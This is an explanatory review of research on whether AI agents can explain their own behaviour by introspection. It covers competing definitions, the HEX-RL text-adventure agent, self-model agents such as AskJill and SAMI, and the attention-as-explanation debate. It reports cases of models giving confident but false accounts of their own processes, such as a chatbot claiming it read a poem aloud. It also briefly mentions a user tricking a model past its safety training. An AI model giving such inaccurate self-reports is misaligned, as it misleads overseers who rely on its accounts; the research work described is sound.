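# Can a learning agent explain its own behaviour by introspection? Methods, evidence and limits

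## What does it mean for a machine to explain itself by introspection?

In psychology and philosophy, introspection means learning about one's own mental states by looking inward rather than by watching one's own behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence have borrowed the word for systems that describe themselves. A *self-report* is a statement in ordinary language that a system makes about its own internal state or the causes of its behaviour. For example, a game-playing program can print a reason for its last move, and a chatbot can answer when a user asks why it recommended one flight over another.

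A machine's self-report counts as *introspection* only if it depends on the internal state it describes, and only if the route of that dependence is at least partly internal, rather than entirely through the input or text the system has already produced. Many self-reports don't meet this standard. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so they can produce similar descriptions whatever is going on inside them. Some researchers think this definition is too strict, and others think it is too loose. The choice of definition determines what an experiment has to show. Most work on self-report sets aside the separate question of whether machines have experiences.

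### Agents, policies and internal states

A learning agent acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to change how it acts. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the standard formal version. The agent's *policy* is a function that assigns an action to each state, and rewards from the environment shift the policy towards actions that bring more reward. If the policy is a neural network, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine which action it assigns to each state. The same definition covers a language model working as an agent, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text or a command to a tool.

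The agent's internal state comes between the observation and the action. Some agents store facts in a *knowledge graph*, as triples of subject, relation and object. An agent in a text adventure might read that there is an egg in a bird's nest in a tree, and store "egg, is in, nest" and "nest, is in, tree". Anyone can read the graph, and a few lines of code can turn a triple into a sentence.

A neural network has no such readable list. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it computes for a given piece of input is an *activation*. For the word "egg" in "the egg is in the nest", a language model might compute a list of several thousand numbers that begins 0.21, −1.30, 0.07. Modern language models are transformers, a type of network in which each text position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result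 to it. If h₃ is the vector after layer 3, and F₄ is the computation that layer 4 performs, then h₄ = h₃ + F₄(h₃). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information from an early layer can persist into later ones, where the computation that produces a self-report could in principle use it.

Usually no single number in the list means "egg", so researchers need tools to interpret the list. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to take another model's activation as input and describe it in words. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations, which is called *steering*.

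### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose the agent in the text adventure climbs the tree and prints, "I climbed the tree because the egg is in the nest." A listener can take three claims from that sentence, and they need different evidence. The simplest, about state, is that the agent's graph contained the triple "egg, is in, nest" when it moved. Inspecting the graph is enough to check this. The second, about cause, is that this triple led the policy to choose climbing. Testing that requires deleting the triple, running the policy again from the same position and seeing whether the agent still climbs. The third, suggested by the word "because", is that the agent would have walked past the tree if there had been no egg in the nest.

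Suppose that climbing trees nearly always brought a reward during training, so the policy learned to choose "climb" whenever the word "tree" appears on the screen, whatever the graph contains. The agent would still climb if we deleted the triple. Its report described its state correctly but gave the wrong cause for its action, and a reader could not detect that error from the wording.

A claim about what caused an action and a claim about what the agent would otherwise have done are usually both true or both false, but one can be true without the other. For example, the egg triple may have caused the agent to climb the tree, while the graph also held "jewel, is in, nest", which would have made the agent climb if the egg triple had been missing. Deleting only the egg triple would then leave the agent's choice unchanged, so that test would miss the cause.

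An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually influenced the behaviour, and *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A *confabulation* is a confident, false account of one's own state or reasons, given without intent to deceive. The term comes from the study of humans, who confabulate readily. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a good example from a machine. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said that the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The list is an entirely plausible description of a human poet at work. Comșa and Shanahan allow that parts of it map loosely onto real computation, since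 the rhyme in the opening lines did influence the later ones, but they judge the whole to be most likely a fabrication that imitates human self-reports.

Researchers use the term "introspection" in different ways. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's self-description matches its behaviour, and "grounding" to mean that the description arises from the process it describes. They speak of introspection only where both hold. Their experiments also show that a model can perform a task well yet describe its own behaviour poorly. They trained a model to choose between products on behalf of fictitious characters with hidden preferences. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the preferences it reported correlated with its own choices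 at only about 0.25.

### The lightweight definition

Comșa and Shanahan propose the least demanding definition now in use. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call the definition lightweight because it drops two features that many philosophers attach to introspection. One is immediacy, the idea that nothing stands between a mind and its own states. The other is *privileged access*, which is access to information about itself that a system can use in its report and that an observer of its inputs and outputs cannot obtain equally well. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate privileged access with the example of hunger. A hungry person knows they are hungry without consulting evidence, while others have to rely on the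 person's face, words or physiological measurements.

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by applying a theory of mind to their own behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan adopt this kind of view to describe language models, without committing themselves to it for humans.

The elephant poem does not meet Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition because the causal link is missing. Their successful example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The user sets the temperature, and the model cannot read it directly. Humans have no equivalent, so a model cannot report its temperature correctly just by copying the way people talk about introspection. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature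 was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, remarked that the sentence was simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote a line about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". This meets the lightweight definition because the temperature shaped the style of the sentence, and the model based its report on reasoning about that style. Comșa and Shanahan offered these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often such reports are correct.

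### Objections to it

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a self-report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. The subject's bodily state would have caused a correct answer, yet hardly anyone would call that answer introspection. They also argue that introspection would be valuable because it could spare people the need for an outside evaluator, and a model that merely reads its own output does nothing that an outside evaluator could not do.

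They also tested the temperature case on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, asking for a factual, a neutral or a "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models judged the same sentences as accurately as the model that wrote them, but neither did better than chance. The thermometer example counts against the definition, but these results count more against the temperature example. The definition also requires accuracy, and reports that are right no more often than guesses do not reliably meet that requirement.

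Song and colleagues define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party who has no special knowledge and uses the same amount of computation or less. Applying this definition requires working out the best method such a third party could use. They concede that, oddly, a shortcut to the value of a single neuron would count as introspection unless the definition explicitly excludes such low-level states.

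Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises three philosophical objections to the lightweight account. One is that introspection takes time and so needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a chatbot has only a transcript that the system rereads at every turn. Comșa and Shanahan had foreseen part of this problem, noting that any model could take over another's conversation and carry on as if it had been there all along. To limit the problem, they asked the model for the sentence and the report in a single response.

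Zakharova next objects that a model judging temperature from a sentence about elephants could be mistaken about whose temperature it is, a mistake that introspection seems to rule out. A person can be wrong about being hungry, but cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" The model could make this mistake because the sentence would support the same verdict about any model that had written it. Finally, Zakharova argues that if monitoring and communicating one's own states is enough for introspection, then a smart heating system introspects when its thermostats exchange readings and send updates to the owner's phone.

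The objection that introspection requires a persisting subject would exclude every current language model, however its reports came about, so it cannot help sort good self-reports from bad ones. Zakharova also grants that a subject lasting only a moment might conceivably introspect. The objection about misidentification applies to reports that pass through public text, but it might not apply to a report that drew directly on the model's own activations. The heating system example is harder to dismiss, because it is a problem for any definition based only on what a system monitors and reports.

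### Lindsey's four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) defines a model as introspectively aware if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria. The definition excludes descriptions derived from public text and adds a further requirement.

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. A model that reports knowing something it does not know fails here.
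- **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have brought a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it fails if it produces the phrase because training taught it to.
- **Internality.** The causal influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. Suppose a user has tricked a model past its safety training, and the model works this out by reading its strange replies in the conversation. Another reader could draw the same conclusion.
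- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must have registered the fact about its state internally before or while it reports it. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model towards the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the push then supplies "love". The sentence is true, and its cause is internal, but nothing in the model represented the thought as a thought.

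Lindsey did not demonstrate the last criterion directly. In the experiments, Lindsey places the activation pattern of a known concept inside a model and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. A "yes" cannot just be the concept appearing in the model's output, because the model must take a further step from the concept to the fact that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four criteria and likewise claims only a "functional" metacognitive interpretation for its results.

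Lindsey's definition covers states. It excludes predictions of the form "in situation X I would do Y", which Lindsey prefers to call self-modelling. Its grounding condition connects the state to the report, but doesn't require the state to have influenced what the system did. The tree-climbing agent could read "egg, is in, nest" from its graph by a valid internal route and still be wrong that the egg made it climb. Atkinson and colleagues' version of grounding is stricter because it requires the description to arise from the process that produced the behaviour.

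### Two conditions for introspection in the strong sense

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two necessary conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that an outsider could not reconstruct from the input alone. How strict this condition is depends on what the outsider can see or do. Singh and colleagues' outsider sees the input, Aoki and colleagues' sees the input and output texts, and Song and colleagues' may use any method that uses no more computation. For example, a model's preferences might be hidden from someone who reads one conversation but easy to infer for someone who can watch it make a thousand choices.

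Their other condition is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a *second-order representation*, an internal state that represents another internal state. Privileged access does not guarantee this, because a language model uses internal states in everything it does, whether or not it represents them. For example, a model that classifies a film review as positive computes the answer from its activations, but nobody supposes that it is introspecting on them. A model that predicts its own answer by silently working it out would also have privileged access without representing any of its states as states.

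Singh and colleagues explain the difference using the idea of *reflection* in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding tax to a price. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as their types, and act on the descriptions. Transformers always use their activations, but it is an open question whether they also represent descriptions of them that they can act on.

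Accurate self-reports cannot settle whether a machine introspects. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of an activation, its overall size, exceeds a threshold. If tampering usually raises the norm, the rule will detect tampering reliably and by an internal route, but it will monitor itself no more than a thermostat does, as in Zakharova's example of the heating system.

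Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also restrict their argument to introspection in the strong sense of a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. Views that treat self-knowledge as a kind of inference have requirements that are easier to meet, and the two conditions do not refute them. The conditions do suggest what better evidence would look like. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it elsewhere, such as to hedge an answer. It should also be possible to separate the supposed content from the cue by raising the norm without tampering, then tampering without raising the norm, and seeing which of the two the report follows.

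## How does an agent that keeps a knowledge graph explain its actions?

Self-reports are easiest to check when a person can read the internal state they describe. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes an agent whose state is readable in this way. The agent, HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning), plays text adventures, including the game with the egg in the bird's nest, and records what it learns about the game world in a knowledge graph. A neural network reads the graph and picks the next command, and the agent prints some of the facts in the graph as its reasons.

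HEX-RL gives two kinds of explanation. An *immediate explanation* accompanies a single move and lists the facts that carried most weight in the network. A *temporally extended explanation*, which the agent works out after playing, links a move to later moves that depended on it. In *Zork I*, for example, the player has to pick up a lamp early on but earns no points for it. The lamp becomes useful only much later, in a dark place, so no fact about the room where the player finds it explains why taking it is a good move.

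### From game text to triples

The games run in Jericho, a software framework that connects learning agents to interactive fiction. At each step the agent receives four pieces of text: a description of the room, the game's response to the last command, a list of what it is carrying, and the last command. It never sees the full state of the game, so it has to build its picture of the world from these texts.

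To build the graph, Peng and colleagues further trained ALBERT, a small language model, on questions and answers about text games. At each step, the model answers questions such as "Where am I located?", "What is here?" and "What do I have?" The answers become the nodes of the graph, and the questions determine the relations between them. If the answer to "What do I have?" is "egg", the agent adds the triple ⟨player, has, egg⟩. The new triples update the previous graph, Gₜ₋₁, to give the current one, Gₜ.

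The agent also sorts the triples into four sub-graphs:

- **Attributes of objects**, such as ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩.
- **Inventory**, such as ⟨player, has, knife⟩.
- **Objects in the room**, such as ⟨egg, in, forest⟩.
- **Location**, such as ⟨forest, north, house⟩.

This division lets HEX-RL point to single facts. Two earlier agents also kept knowledge graphs, but Q\*BERT's policy did not use the relations, and SHA-KG averaged its attention over large parts of the graph.

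### From the graph to a command

*Attention* is a method in which a network computes a weight for each input and then takes the weighted sum of the inputs. HEX-RL uses it several times. First, a graph attention network gives each node a vector that combines information from the node's neighbours. This produces a vector gₜ that summarises the whole graph, and an encoding g′ₜ,ⱼ of each of the four sub-graphs, where j runs from 1 to 4. A recurrent network, which reads text in sequence, turns the four pieces of text into four vectors oₜ,ᵢ, which together form the matrix oₜ.

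The agent then weighs the pieces of text against the graph:

h = tanh(W₁oₜ ⊕ (W₂gₜ + b₂))

α = softmax(W₃h + b₃)

qₜ = gₜ + Σᵢ αᵢ ⊙ oₜ,ᵢ

Each W is a matrix of weights and each b is a vector of constants, and training sets both. ⊕ means adding a vector to a matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying a vector by its attention weights. The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. qₜ is the summary of the graph plus a weighted sum of the texts.

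The same calculation, with qₜ in place of gₜ and the sub-graphs in place of the texts, gives the weights that HEX-RL uses for its immediate explanations:

u = tanh(W₄g′ₜ ⊕ (W₅qₜ + b₅))

β = softmax(W₆u + b₆)

vₜ = qₜ + Σⱼ βⱼ ⊙ g′ₜ,ⱼ

Here g′ₜ holds the encodings of all four sub-graphs, βⱼ holds the attention weights for sub-graph j, and vₜ is the network's final description of the situation. The vectors h and u are only intermediate steps.

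One recurrent network uses vₜ to choose a command template, such as "put _ in _", and another fills the blanks. A typical game has about 200 templates and a vocabulary of 700 words, which allows 98 million commands (200 × 700²), compared with 240 billion if the agent could choose any four words. A *graph mask* narrows the choice further by allowing only things already in the knowledge graph to fill the blanks. The graph therefore has at least one definite effect on behaviour. If the question-answering model fails to detect an egg, the egg is missing from the graph and the agent cannot type "take egg".

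Peng and colleagues trained the policy by *advantage actor-critic*, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward will follow from a state. A simple form of a move's advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward for the move, s and s′ are the states before and after it, and V is the critic's prediction for a state. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one version, the agent also earned a bonus for adding facts that its graph had never held before, which encouraged exploration. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) points out that, during training, HEX-RL and its predecessors also relied on lists of the commands that the game would accept.

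This training does not reward good explanations. Peng and colleagues treat the attention weights β as a guide to what influenced the choice because the network learned them while learning to score points, but only interventions can establish whether attention identifies causes.

### Reading out an immediate explanation

To explain a move, HEX-RL adds up the values in βⱼ that belong to each node, which gives one number per node. It then takes the k nodes with the highest numbers, together with the relations attached to them, and puts the resulting triples into sentence templates:

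| Sub-graph | Example of a triple | Sentence the agent prints |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩ | "Egg is interactable" |
| Inventory | ⟨player, has, knife⟩ | "I have knife" |
| Objects in the room | ⟨egg, in, forest⟩ | "Egg is in forest" |
| Location | ⟨forest, north, house⟩ | "Forest is in the north of house" |

Suppose the agent has climbed the tree in *Zork I*, and the game describes a large jewelled egg in a nest on the branch. The question-answering model extracts facts including ⟨tree, in, forest⟩ and ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩, and the policy chooses "take egg". The second fact receives the most attention, so the agent prints "egg is interactable" as its explanation.

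A sentence produced in this way accurately reports the agent's state, because the agent copies it from a triple in the graph, but it may still be false about the game. For example, when the agent opens a bottle in the kitchen, it explains, "I have bottle. Bottle is interactable." The room description puts the bottle on the table, so the graph may well have been wrong that the agent had it.

Some of these explanations are also uninformative. Nearly everything a player can use in a text adventure is interactable, so calling an object "interactable" does not distinguish an egg worth taking from a bottle of water.

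### Explaining a whole playthrough

HEX-RL draws its longer explanations from a record of many games. Peng and colleagues had the trained agent play 300 times and saved the game text, graph, action, immediate explanation, score and critic's prediction at every step. Three filters then search this record for later steps that explain an earlier one.

The Bayesian filter looks for steps that tend to occur together. Let A be the step to explain and B a later step. The filter estimates

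P(A | B) = P(B | A) × C(A) / C(B),

where C(A) and C(B) are the numbers of times that A and B occur in the record. P(B | A) is the share of games with A that also contain B, so if each step occurs at most once per game, P(A | B) is simply the share of games with B that also contain A. A value near 1 suggests that B never happens without A. The filter keeps B as a possible reason for A if P(A | B) is above 0.5.

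Let A be "take egg" and B be "open egg". Suppose the agent took the egg in 180 of its 300 games and opened it in 120, always after taking it. Then P(B | A) = 120/180, and P(A | B) = (120/180) × 180/120 = 1. The counts are invented, but Peng and colleagues give the same probability for this pair. The filter keeps "open egg" as a reason for "take egg". It works backwards from the end of the game to assemble a chain of steps that seem to depend on each other.

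Two steps can occur together without one being the reason for the other. If the agent began every game by walking north, P(A | B) would equal 1 with walking north as A and any later step as B, so the filter would return every later step as a reason for walking north.

The remaining filters remove some of these false links. One uses CALM, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on records of people playing text games. HEX-RL gives CALM the text before A, the action at A and the text before B, and CALM proposes 20 likely next actions. The filter keeps B if the action at B is among them. In the example, CALM would read the description of the nest, the command "take egg" and the text at the later step, and "open egg" would need to be among its 20 suggestions.

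The last filter, which Peng and colleagues call semantic, keeps B if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The two commands mention the same thing.
- The graphs at the two steps share an entity, such as the lamp.
- The two steps happen in the same place.
- The step brought a reward, or the critic's prediction for it was far from zero.

"Take egg" and "open egg" both mention the egg, so this pair passes. In the NeurIPS version of the paper by Peng and colleagues, the longer explanation for choosing "go up" at the foot of the tree is "Agent needs this action to: take egg at Up a tree". If the agent opens the egg while still in the tree, the explanation for taking it would follow the same pattern: "Agent needs this action to: open egg at Up a tree".

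This longer explanation has a different source from "egg is interactable". It is closer to the explanations people give when they work out their own motives from their past behaviour. The agent did not consult 300 recorded games before it took the egg, and the filters do not show that anything in the policy represented a plan to open it. Another program could reach nearly the same conclusion from the same record, but it would also need the saved graphs and the critic's predictions, which come from inside the agent.

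### Does explaining cost points?

Designers of learning agents often expect that making an agent explainable will make it play worse. To test this, Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL with four other agents, all trained by advantage actor-critic, on nine Jericho games. LSTM-A2C reads only the text. KG-A2C and SHA-KG build their graphs with hand-written extraction rules, and SHA-KG adds a form of hierarchical attention. Q\*BERT builds its graph by answering questions, as HEX-RL does, but lacks the attention over sub-graphs. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, with the exploration bonus for HEX-RL.

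| Game | LSTM-A2C | KG-A2C | SHA-KG | Q\*BERT | HEX-RL | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zork1 | 27 | 34 | 33.6 | 35 | 30.2 | 350 |
| library | 8.2 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 18 | 13.8 | 30 |
| detective | 141 | 207.9 | 246.1 | 274 | 276.9 | 360 |
| balances | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10.0 | 51 |
| pentari | 50.4 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 50 | 44.7 | 70 |
| ztuu | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 100 |
| ludicorp | 14.4 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 18 | 17.6 | 150 |
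| deephome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |
| temple | 8 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.6 | 35 |
| Average completion | 22.6% | 27.3% | 27.2% | 30.8% | 28.2% | 100% |

HEX-RL has a higher average score than every agent except Q\*BERT, which is the most similar agent and so the fairest comparison. If we use each agent's best score on each game instead, HEX-RL comes first, with 35.8% against 34.9% for Q\*BERT. Peng and colleagues conclude that explainability did not reduce performance. The averages are a little less favourable, since HEX-RL scored clearly lower than Q\*BERT on *zork1*, *library* and *pentari*, but any loss in performance was small.

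None of these agents played well by current standards. General-purpose language models now play the same games, and the updated results of *TALES* (2025), a collection of text-adventure tests, include models as recent as Claude Fable 5. HEX-RL remains interesting because people can inspect its state, which they can't do with those models.

### What people made of the explanations

Peng and colleagues first tested the immediate explanations on 40 people recruited online, most of whom did not know the games. They compared these explanations with ones that copied the stretch of game text with the highest α weights. When the agent used a key in *library*, for instance, the text-based explanation was "The shelves are nearly bare", and the graph-based one was "I have key. Key is interactable."

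The 60 pairs of explanations came from *zork1*, *library* and *balances*. Each participant read ten pairs, and at least five people judged each pair. They said which explanation made them more confident that the agent had chosen well, which sounded more like human thinking, and which helped them understand the choice. The majority preferred the graph-based explanations on all three questions, though by a slightly smaller margin for human-likeness, and the differences were statistically significant. People who preferred the text-based explanations found them intuitive, though often incoherent, and thought the graph-based ones were robotic.

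Answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (0.89 between human-likeness and understandability), so participants may have been expressing one overall preference three times. They also had no access to the network, which means the study could measure only how plausible the explanations were, not whether they were faithful.

In a further study, people read a playthrough with its goal and rated the explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on five statements. The immediate and longer explanations received similar ratings for confidence, human-likeness, understandability and readability. The longer ones scored significantly higher on whether readers could understand why the agent took this sequence of actions, given the goal. Most participants said a condensed account of the whole game made the agent's goals easier to follow than a comment on every step.

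To find out what the filters contributed, Peng and colleagues added them one at a time and had 30 people rate the explanations. Adding CALM to the Bayesian filter significantly improved the ratings for confidence and understandability. Adding the semantic filter as well improved all three ratings. Peng and colleagues conclude that all three filters are necessary, but they never tested the semantic filter without CALM, or either of them without the Bayesian filter, so a simpler combination might have done as well.

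### Where HEX-RL's explanations fail

Peng and colleagues name two causes of bad immediate explanations. Sometimes the question-answering model makes a mistake, and the explanation repeats it. At other times the graph cannot represent the real reason. When the agent walked west in *library*, its explanation was "I am in the Rare Books now", which is true but doesn't explain why it went west. The agent has to choose its explanation from triples about places, objects and attributes, and it has none about purposes.

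The appendix also lists "tree is interactable" as a failed explanation of "go up", yet the figure that introduces the method uses almost the same sentence to illustrate a success. Without an agreed standard for a correct explanation, even the system's designers can judge similar sentences differently.

The longer explanations fail when many routes lead to the same result. In one game the agent wandered through the forest, circled the white house and finally opened a window. The explanation should have listed the steps that mattered, but it included only the last one. The Bayesian filter causes this. If the agent can reach the window by six equally common routes, a step that belongs to only one of them appears in about a sixth of the successful games, far below the threshold of 0.5. Explanations therefore get worse as games offer more choice. This is a serious limit, because people are more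 likely to need an explanation when an agent had many options.

### Agents with a written model of themselves

HEX-RL's graph describes the game world and contains nothing about how HEX-RL works, so the agent could not answer a question about its own goals or methods. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, argues that an agent needs a model of itself, in a form suited to explaining, before it can give meaningful explanations. Ashok Goel's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has built several agents on this principle.

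The group writes the self-model in a format called Task-Method-Knowledge, or TMK. Tasks specify the agent's goals and the inputs and outputs of each. Methods describe how the agent reaches those goals, usually as a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and the steps between them. Knowledge defines the concepts that the tasks and methods use. The model is hierarchical, so a method can break a large task into smaller ones with their own methods.

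Goel, Sikka and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, added a question-answering agent called AskJill to Skillsync, which matches companies' training needs with college courses. They gave AskJill a partial model of Skillsync, with 41 terms and 10 tasks. If a user types "What is an alignment score?", a classifier labels it a vocabulary question, a set of rules turns it into a database query, and AskJill returns the stored definition. In a trial with seven users, AskJill answered 200 of 219 questions correctly. Of the 19 it missed, 10 had nothing to do with Skillsync, such as a question about the weather, and one contained a serious language error. The other 8 used terms the developers had since removed from Skillsync's interface.

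AskJill could explain what Skillsync does in general but not why it made a particular recommendation. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest storing a trace of each decision, which the agent could replay when a user asks about it.

More recent versions use a language model to write the answers. *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (Sushri, Dass and colleagues, 2024) describes one for VERA, a program in which students build and simulate ecosystems. VERA's developers wrote a TMK model of it by hand from the software's documentation. When a student asks a question, GPT-3.5 classifies it, a search program retrieves the four most relevant parts of the model, and GPT-3.5 composes and refines an answer from them.

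The developer of the explanation module rated its answers to 66 test questions. All the answers received the top rating for recall, precision and accuracy, except one that was rated medium for precision. Sushri and colleagues accept that the developer's familiarity with the module may have biased the results. They had also chosen questions that do not depend on context. One of these, "Why did my simulation give this particular output?", sounds like it is about a single event, but the answer came from a model that describes simulations in general.

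Neither AskJill nor VERA introspects by the definition used so far, because their answers depend on a description that people wrote. If a programmer changed how VERA runs its simulations but not the description, VERA would keep giving the old explanation. AskJill's 8 questions about discarded terms show how easily such a description becomes outdated. HEX-RL does not have this problem, because its policy reads the same graph that its explanations quote.

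Goel's group has since moved closer to explaining individual decisions. Their agent SAMI introduces students in online courses to classmates with shared interests. It extracts these interests from the students' posts and stores them in a graph. Preston de Miranda and colleagues extended SAMI to answer questions such as "Why was I matched with student x?" (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, eds., 2025, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*). A language model classifies the question, the program retrieves the relevant facts from the graph, and the model turns them into an answer. All 25 test answers received full marks for correctness and completeness, although the test used posts by the research team instead of a real class.

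The matching algorithm used the same graph, so these answers are more likely to reflect the actual decision. But SAMI looks up what two students have in common and presents that as the reason for the match, without checking a record of what the algorithm did. The developers also want SAMI to say whether a student would have had a different match if they had mentioned an interest in reading. A reliable answer would require changing the graph and running the matching again, but the procedure they describe doesn't include those steps.

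SAMI can also revise its graph when a user corrects it. *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) gives the example of a student who lives in Atlanta and mentions being born in Seoul. SAMI wrongly records Seoul as the student's current home. When the student objects, SAMI finds the entry, replaces it and explains the change step by step. Over ten semesters, SAMI has served more than 11,000 users, who often asked for such corrections. A network's weights would be much harder to correct in this way, because no single weight stores the student's home.

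The group also uses TMK models for Ivy, a coach that explains the skills taught in an online course rather than its own workings. Writing the models by hand had limited how much of the course Ivy could cover. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts them from teaching materials under expert guidance, which allowed Ivy to cover the whole course for 115 learners in spring 2026. *From Explanation to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a TMK model still contains only the correct procedure, so Ivy cannot use it to tell one kind of mistake from another. An agent's model of itself would have the same weakness, since a description of how the agent should work does little to explain to a user why it malfunctioned.

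### Explaining from a record of what happened

An agent that keeps a record of its decisions can also explain the ones that went wrong. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) applies this idea to robots controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that checks conditions and selects actions. While the robot works, it stores snapshots of the tree and of the variables that describe its situation. When a user asks why it did one thing rather than another, the program goes back to the relevant snapshot and searches for changes in the circumstances that would have led to the other action. This shows what the robot would have done in other circumstances, which HEX-RL's immediate explanations do not. The quality of the search is limited by the model of the robot's surroundings that the designers supply.

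*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reviews a framework by Stange and colleagues in which a robot uses working memory and episodic memory to describe how it reached a decision. The paper also covers a design in which a separate diagnostic layer adds possible causes of failure to the robot's general knowledge about actions.

For agents built on language models, the usual record is a log of messages, tool calls and results. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns such logs into explanations in two stages. In the first stage, the program divides the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent treats a requirement as settled in its next action and whether the log contains evidence that it is. A language model proposes these entries, and fixed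 rules reject any that do not point to a supporting place in the log. If an agent acts as though it has found a date but the log doesn't contain one, the report marks that requirement as ungrounded. In the second stage, a language model writes the explanation using only the checked report.

The checking made a large difference. On 32 logs that people had analysed by hand, the program's reports recovered an average of 81.6% of the human entries. When the same language model filled in the same form in a single attempt, it recovered 6.1%. This figure is so low partly because any error in an entry made the whole entry count as wrong. Human judges also read explanations that the language model had written directly from the logs. They found 73% of these reasonably complete but rejected 46% outright as unfaithful to the log.

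Vineis and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it agrees with the log. The program infers what the agent took to be settled from what the agent did next, as any outside observer could. Its explanations are therefore useful for auditing, but they cannot reveal an influence that never appeared in the logged text.

Giving a language-model agent a graph of facts would not close this gap by itself. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of such systems, memory affects an agent's behaviour mainly through the prompt. The program retrieves stored facts and adds them to the text the model reads. The agent can then accurately list the facts it retrieved, but the model may have ignored any of them.

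## Do the facts the agent names cause its actions?

Peng and colleagues say that HEX-RL's attention identifies the facts that "most influenced" its choice of action. This is a causal claim, but their experiments measured only game scores and people's opinions of the explanations. Researchers had been debating since 2019 whether attention weights reveal influence, mostly by testing networks that classify text.

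### The dispute over attention

Suppose a network labels a film review as negative and gives most of its attention to the word "waste". That word may not have caused the label. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains predictions, words with high attention weights should also rank as important on other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

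"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with two other measures. One is how much the output changes when a word is removed. The other is the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word. In most tasks, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was only about 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These networks used a recurrent encoder, which mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector before attention weighs it. With a simpler encoder that kept the words separate, the correlation rose to between 0.5 and 0.8.

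Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. Shuffling the weights in the film review changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They could also move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get essentially the same prediction. For many other texts, they found very different weights that gave the same result. One exception was a network that detected diabetes from hospital notes. Changing its attention weights usually changed a positive prediction, perhaps because a few words provided most of the evidence.

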